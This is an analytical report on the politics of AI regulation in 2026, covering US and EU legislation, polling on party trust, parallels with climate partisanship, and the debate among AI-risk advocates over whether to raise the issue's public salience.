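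The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the list of traits would cover systems people already use.

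That bill has not become law either, but more cautious Democrats have come to share one of its concerns. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a moderate senator from Colorado, asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider the same ban. In the same letter, he also asked for outside evaluation of AI systems and suggested a special Senate committee on AI (Hickenlooper, 2026).

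Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan within days. He wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Seven months earlier, hardly any congressional staff had expected AI to matter much to voters. Several things had happened since, including warnings from inside the AI industry, disruptive computer outages and the votes against data centers, so the Sanders bill may have had little to do with the change. Only Democratic senators choose their leader, so Van Hollen's plan is strong evidence that AI has become important to them, but weaker evidence of how important they think it is to the public.

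### Europe's delays and one new ban

EU legislators have postponed AI rules they had already passed, even though many Europeans worry about the technology. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, about half of adults in Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in the United States.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for companies whose systems carry a high risk to people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were set to start in August 2026. In July 2025, large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year delay, and the European Commission proposed a delay that November. The final amendment moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on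 AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The same amendment made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, far sooner than the postponed duties will. The Grok scandal had made such images notorious while the EU was negotiating the amendment.

This is roughly what the theory of quiet politics would predict. Few voters know what a hiring system's risk assessment should contain, but most understand what a fake nude photograph is. Officials also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The ban was easier to agree on because few large companies wanted to defend these apps.

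### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Americans haven't settled on either party on AI policy. In Pew's July survey, 23% of adults agreed with Republicans on the issue, 22% agreed with Democrats and 51% agreed with neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Pew also asked about 11 other issues, and no more than 33% said "neither" on any of them.

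More people pick a party when polls press them to choose, but these polls differ on which party is ahead. In April, Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, also within the margin. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

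A more Democratic sample can't easily explain that last difference, because the two September polls were much closer on other issues.

| Issue | Party lead, Times/Siena | Party lead, Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Democrats by 7 | Democrats by 6 |
| Immigration | Democrats by 7 | Democrats by 3 |
| Cost of living | Democrats by 8 | Democrats by 13 |
| AI | Republicans by 2 | Democrats by 13 |

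The 15-point gap on AI suggests that many people have no firm view of the parties on this issue, so that a slightly different question or a week of news can change their answer. Rothschild notes that both parties' positions keep shifting. Trump wants to build AI as fast as possible and has attacked people who warn about its dangers, while some Republicans are more cautious. Democrats call the issue urgent but don't agree on what to do.

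Voters do seem to know which policy they prefer. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A party that supported them could presumably benefit, but only if voters could tell which party that was and cared enough to act on it.

### Could AI become partisan, as climate change did?

Climate change was not always a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) cites Gallup polls showing that in 1997 about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with around two fifths of Republicans.

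Much of the change came from politicians and interest groups. President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore backed the 1997 Kyoto agreement to cut emissions, which linked the issue to Democrats. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent heavily to cast doubt on climate science. Many Republicans disliked the proposed remedies, mostly taxes and regulation, for other reasons, so denying the problem was a convenient way to reject them. Later, Republicans who supported action risked losing a primary. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his in 2010, though he had also angered conservatives by voting to bail out banks.

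The 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium is weak evidence of lasting agreement, because the two parties can oppose the same measure and still move apart on what to do instead. This happened with climate policy after July 1997, when senators voted 95–0 against joining a treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

Some of the same conditions now exist for AI. The president has taken a side, the best-known bills come from the left, and regulation is again the main remedy. Hickenlooper wrote that a new committee could help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That is a sensible aim for a party, but it gives Republicans a reason to resist. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

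The politics of AI differ from those of climate change in some ways. AI's critics include prominent Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley, and Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium. Most Republican voters oppose a data center near them, and they support keeping AI under human control about as much as Democrats do. The industry is also divided, with AI super PACs on both sides of the debate over regulation and in both parties. Fossil fuel companies had no similarly wealthy rival that wanted stricter rules.

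Republican members of Congress have so far been able to criticise AI companies without openly defying President Trump, because no major safety bill has reached his desk. If one does in 2027 and he vetoes it, a vote to override the veto would force them to choose between the bill and the president. It would also give their voters a clear signal about AI, which neither party has yet done.

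## Should people worried about AI risk try to raise its salience?

Raising the salience of AI risk makes the most sense for people who want to stop a bad law or win a vote on a bill that experts have already drafted. It is a less reliable way to get detailed safety rules, because voters who get angry about AI may support something else. Campaigners and policy experts disagree about how serious that risk is and whether quiet negotiation works better.

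### From private meetings to public campaigns

For years, most people working on AI safety tried to persuade researchers, company executives and officials, and largely ignored the public. They thought the subject was hard to explain, and some feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they were worried about. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, says this fear wasn't paranoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned that AI could cause human extinction, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

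The preference for quiet work weakened after 2023. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction from AI, published his warnings in *Time* magazine. About a year later, a survey of 17 prominent safety experts on the field's mistakes found that their main complaints included insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers in 2025, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices.

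*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that insiders had run out of people to persuade because AI researchers had made up their minds, the new Trump administration was hostile, and technology enthusiasts online had picked sides. Most of the public had never heard the argument, and many people assumed that programmers write AI systems line by line and understand how they work.

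The claim about officials looks too pessimistic in hindsight. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and that the number has doubled about every five and a half months. The post also estimates that most of the world's top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, insiders still have plenty to do. However, CeSIA's own work is briefing policymakers, and the post advises readers to discount its claims for that reason.

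### The case for involving the public

Companies have a large advantage in private lobbying. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics, according to lobbying figures cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own.

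Baumgartner's study of Washington lobbying showed that the side that spends less can still win. But money seems to help most in blocking change, and supporters of federal safety rules need to change policy. The spending gap is smaller in elections, and supporters of AI regulation outspent their opponents in the Bores race.

Most Americans already lean toward caution, so in the model of a candidate choosing between a donor and voters, *d* favours AI guardrails. Campaigners would only need to raise *s*, the share of people who would switch their vote. However, polls show much clearer support for guardrails in general than for any particular rule, such as outside audits of advanced models.

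Public attention may also help after a law passes. CeSIA's head worries that without it, regulators might never impose meaningful penalties under the EU's AI Act, even on companies that plainly break the rules. Keeping the public's attention through years of enforcement would be hard, because it usually fades sooner.

Another argument is about consent. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, objects that AI companies are reshaping society without asking anyone. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI safety, told Transformer that people without a voice in the debate can't expect solutions that benefit them.

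One argument for raising the salience of AI risk is that people have a right to a say over risks to their own lives. This argument doesn't depend on whether campaigns work. Someone who accepts it could object to a dozen experts writing a law in private, even if that law would be better than the one Congress would write in public. But the right to a say supports telling people plainly what is at stake more than it supports choosing whichever message frightens them most.

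Staying quiet also leaves public discussion of AI risk to others. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism didn't produce the violence one might have expected. An opponent of public campaigns could cite the same attack as a reason for less alarming language, and a single case can't settle the disagreement.

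### Leicht's case for keeping quiet

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the most detailed case against raising salience. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience* (2026), accepts that voters will notice AI whatever campaigners do. His argument runs as follows:

1. Voters will see that AI is important without seeing clearly what it does. Its benefits are spread thinly through the economy, while a round of layoffs is easy to notice.
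2. They will blame AI for things it didn't cause. If unemployment rises for any reason, many people will say AI is responsible.
3. Politicians will fit AI into fights they are already having. Sanders sees another case of unaccountable corporations, and Josh Hawley sees another reason to distrust big technology companies.
4. Support for AI rules will then depend on how voters feel about the economy and the parties, even if the risks from AI haven't changed.
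5. Simple, popular measures will beat precise ones.

Leicht's main example is the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to halt data center construction. He thinks safety advocates helped draw the two into the debate and got an incoherent proposal in return, one that even sympathetic people defend mainly as a way to "send a message".

Leicht thinks raising salience makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a clumsy law would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, at great cost to the economy. The law would lower a 1% chance to 0.9%, but it would lower a 40% chance to 36%, a reduction 40 times as large for the same cost. Leicht acknowledges that people who think disaster is very likely will take the gamble of raising salience.

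He doesn't want every issue kept quiet. On some, public attention is unavoidable or necessary for anything to happen. Legislators would never agree in private to large-scale redistribution for workers who lose out to AI, for example. He would settle other issues, including international treaties and rules for the most advanced models, before the public gets interested, because a policy that is nearly right could be worse than none. Heavy-handed rules might lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where the public has even less influence over them.

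Where AI will get public attention anyway, Leicht advises people to prepare good policies before politicians propose bad ones. For example, a politician worried about jobs might want to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. An adviser could persuade her beforehand that a higher corporate income tax would be just as popular and work better. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, applies the same idea to child safety. He would have legislators require tests for flattery and deception in chatbots instead of age limits, since both traits are also worrying in more capable systems. He expected the best chance for a federal law to come between the midterms and the start of the presidential primaries, around late 2027, when candidates begin to prefer a fight to a compromise.

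### Does quiet bargaining do better?

The 2026 midterms support Leicht's claim that AI policy can follow the economy, since they weakened preemption mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI's salience was low at the time, so keeping an issue out of public attention doesn't protect it from national politics. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act negotiated with little public attention, and the election still changed the terms of any deal.

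Leicht's worry about misplaced blame also has some support. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* expected AI to be "background music" that amplified anxiety about the economy. A reader of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* described people whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work, and who conclude that AI is a scam companies use as an excuse to cut staff. Someone who believes this has good reason to oppose AI companies, but little reason to support precautions against AI that is too capable.

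Misplaced anger doesn't always ruin a policy. Anger over Snowden's disclosures strengthened a privacy law in Europe and hurt one in Washington, which fits Leicht's view that public anger is hard to steer.

The evidence on how salience affects the precision of policy is more mixed. Fear of nuclear power produced both sensible and clumsy rules, while public attention strengthened long, technical laws on car safety and European privacy. Drafts of both laws existed before the scandals broke, which supports Leicht's advice to prepare early more than his general warning about salience.

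Quiet bargaining can also damage a carefully written rule. With few voters watching, the governors of California and New York rejected or removed the strictest provisions of AI safety bills. Industry's resistance to those provisions doesn't mean they were badly designed. A fair comparison is therefore between a law that public anger has distorted and one that lobbyists have weakened.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether companies would accept reasonable rules without public pressure. Leicht says safety groups have rich donors, good policy ideas and officials who will listen, unlike "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco. He concedes that advocates have a rational motive to raise salience if companies refuse to compromise. He wants them to get a deal before a populist backlash arrives, using the prospect of that backlash as leverage.

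That strategy seems to need someone who can produce a backlash. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a post defending insider work, acknowledges that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders then used. Insiders may therefore depend on public campaigners whose proposals they dislike. This arrangement is fragile because a group that has told its supporters they may all die can't easily call off its campaign in return for a modest concession, such as a rule on incident reports.

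### Can the public have its say later?

Leicht admits that his approach would delay the public's say on AI, and writes that this keeps him up at night. But he argues that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results afterwards. He would give officials until at least the next presidential election to produce results in relative quiet.

Legislatures make a lot of law this way. Few voters have views on how regulators certify aircraft engines, but voters can punish a government if planes start to crash. They can also demand better rules after a crash, but not after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. An official's record on catastrophic AI risk might look perfect until the safeguards failed.

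The answer also assumes that voters will eventually find out what their representatives did. Leicht suggests that industry and safety groups could coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from raising certain AI issues, in which case voters may never learn that there was a decision to judge. Avoiding publicity during negotiations is ordinary legislative work, but spending money to keep politicians quiet is much closer to donor-driven politics, even if the donors mean well.

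### Which concern should come first?

Some campaigners think they should talk about extinction because it is what they are worried about. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that listeners can tell when someone is hiding their real concern. A friend of Soares helped draft California's SB 1047, and Soares had advised the friend to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, the friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed, but Soares thought the bill was already too mild. He thought politicians saw annual safety reports as a strange response to the threat of extinction, and believed the bill was a way to protect big companies from competitors.

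Soares accepts that the veto was consistent with both views. California's governor later signed a milder law, SB 53. This favours the friend's view of how to pass a bill, but it doesn't show whether a bolder campaign would have won more support for stronger rules.

The best example of an extinction campaign winning over politicians comes from Britain. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. Messages about extinction did poorly in experiments with the public, but a lawmaker in a private briefing has time to ask questions. Backing a campaign is also much easier than voting for a law that companies oppose.

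Other campaigners would start with jobs, children or data centers. Sherman worries mainly about extinction, but he told Transformer that the movement has to take "side roads" to reach that issue. McCoy thinks these everyday harms all stem from a few unaccountable executives and investors holding too much power. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise proposes building a coalition around the concentration of power and wealth. Trippenbach and colleagues think that everyday concerns can create demand for AI policy more broadly.

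### Would the coalition hold together?

People who join a campaign over one AI problem may not support action on another. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data center and researchers writing about superintelligence. A PauseAI organiser recalled that a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but that this brought in no one.

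Much depends on what each group would settle for.

| Concern | A measure that might satisfy people | Likely effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Data centers pay for their own power | Small, unless the cost slows AI development |
| Jobs | Retraining and better unemployment benefits | Small |
| Children | Age limits on chatbots | Small |
| Children | Tests for deception in chatbots | Possibly useful, if the tests also cover more capable models |
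| Corporate power | Outside oversight of the largest developers | Depends on whether the overseers look for dangerous abilities |

A company facing such a coalition can satisfy its most popular members and ignore the others. Something like this has already happened in Congress, where compromises on preemption repeatedly spared state laws on children but not those on catastrophic risk. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that rules passed for other reasons could make it harder to pass later rules to prevent extinction. Defenders of a broad coalition reply that extinction ranks last among the public's AI worries, so people worried about it may need allies to get it on the agenda.

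Coalitions whose members have different motives work better when the goal is to stop something. Leicht notes that the opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people on Steve Bannon's show who were worried about extinction. They didn't have to agree on a law of their own. Now that Congress is discussing what to pass, he thinks their differences matter much more.

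*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a 2025 essay by Leicht, gave further reasons to doubt that safety advocates could keep control of a mass movement. Useful policies change as the technology does, but supporters may feel betrayed when leaders drop a demand that those supporters have marched for. Advocates also can't observe whether the risk of extinction is falling, so they can't adjust their tactics in response, as a road safety campaign can by counting deaths. Leicht also feared that opponents would call an organised movement fake and use its worst moments to discredit experts. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

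Earlier disputes only partly justify the fear of looking fake. Fake comments discredited real ones in the net neutrality dispute, but legislators took California's privacy initiative seriously even though one rich man was paying for it, because voters were going to decide it. Being called fake probably does more damage to letters and protests than to campaigns that end in a vote.

Protests about superintelligence have also been small. The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that protests held before most people understand the issue make it look like a fringe cause. In the comments, a PauseAI organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get large ones. Another reader, who had campaigned against SOPA, didn't remember small protests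 leading up to the large ones. Others pointed out that spontaneous protests usually draw on existing groups and habits.

### What would the companies prefer?

AI companies that oppose regulation have good reason to keep attention low. Leicht points out that donors can often persuade a politician to talk about something else, because she has little stake in AI until she has spoken about it. Attacking a politician can instead draw attention to AI, as Bores thought the spending against him did.

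Companies can also change the subject. In early 2026, Leicht thought the most promising plan for supporters of preemption was to attach it to a child safety bill, since few legislators want to be on record voting against child safety. Marc Andreessen, one of the main funders of Leading the Future, has dismissed public campaigns about AI risk as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money", which moves the argument from whether AI is dangerous to who funds the people who say it is.

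Leicht advises companies to compromise instead. Politicians who support the industry need something believable to say about jobs, and he suggests admitting that some people will lose work and offering them generous but temporary help. He warns that companies that resist all rules gain a few months without regulation but risk much harsher regulation later.

Whether companies take this advice will depend on what they expect voters to do. ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview with Leicht, discusses how even a little AI-caused unemployment could upend national politics. Companies have a strong reason to settle now if they expect layoffs on that scale before 2028, but they can wait if they expect voters to stay focused on prices.
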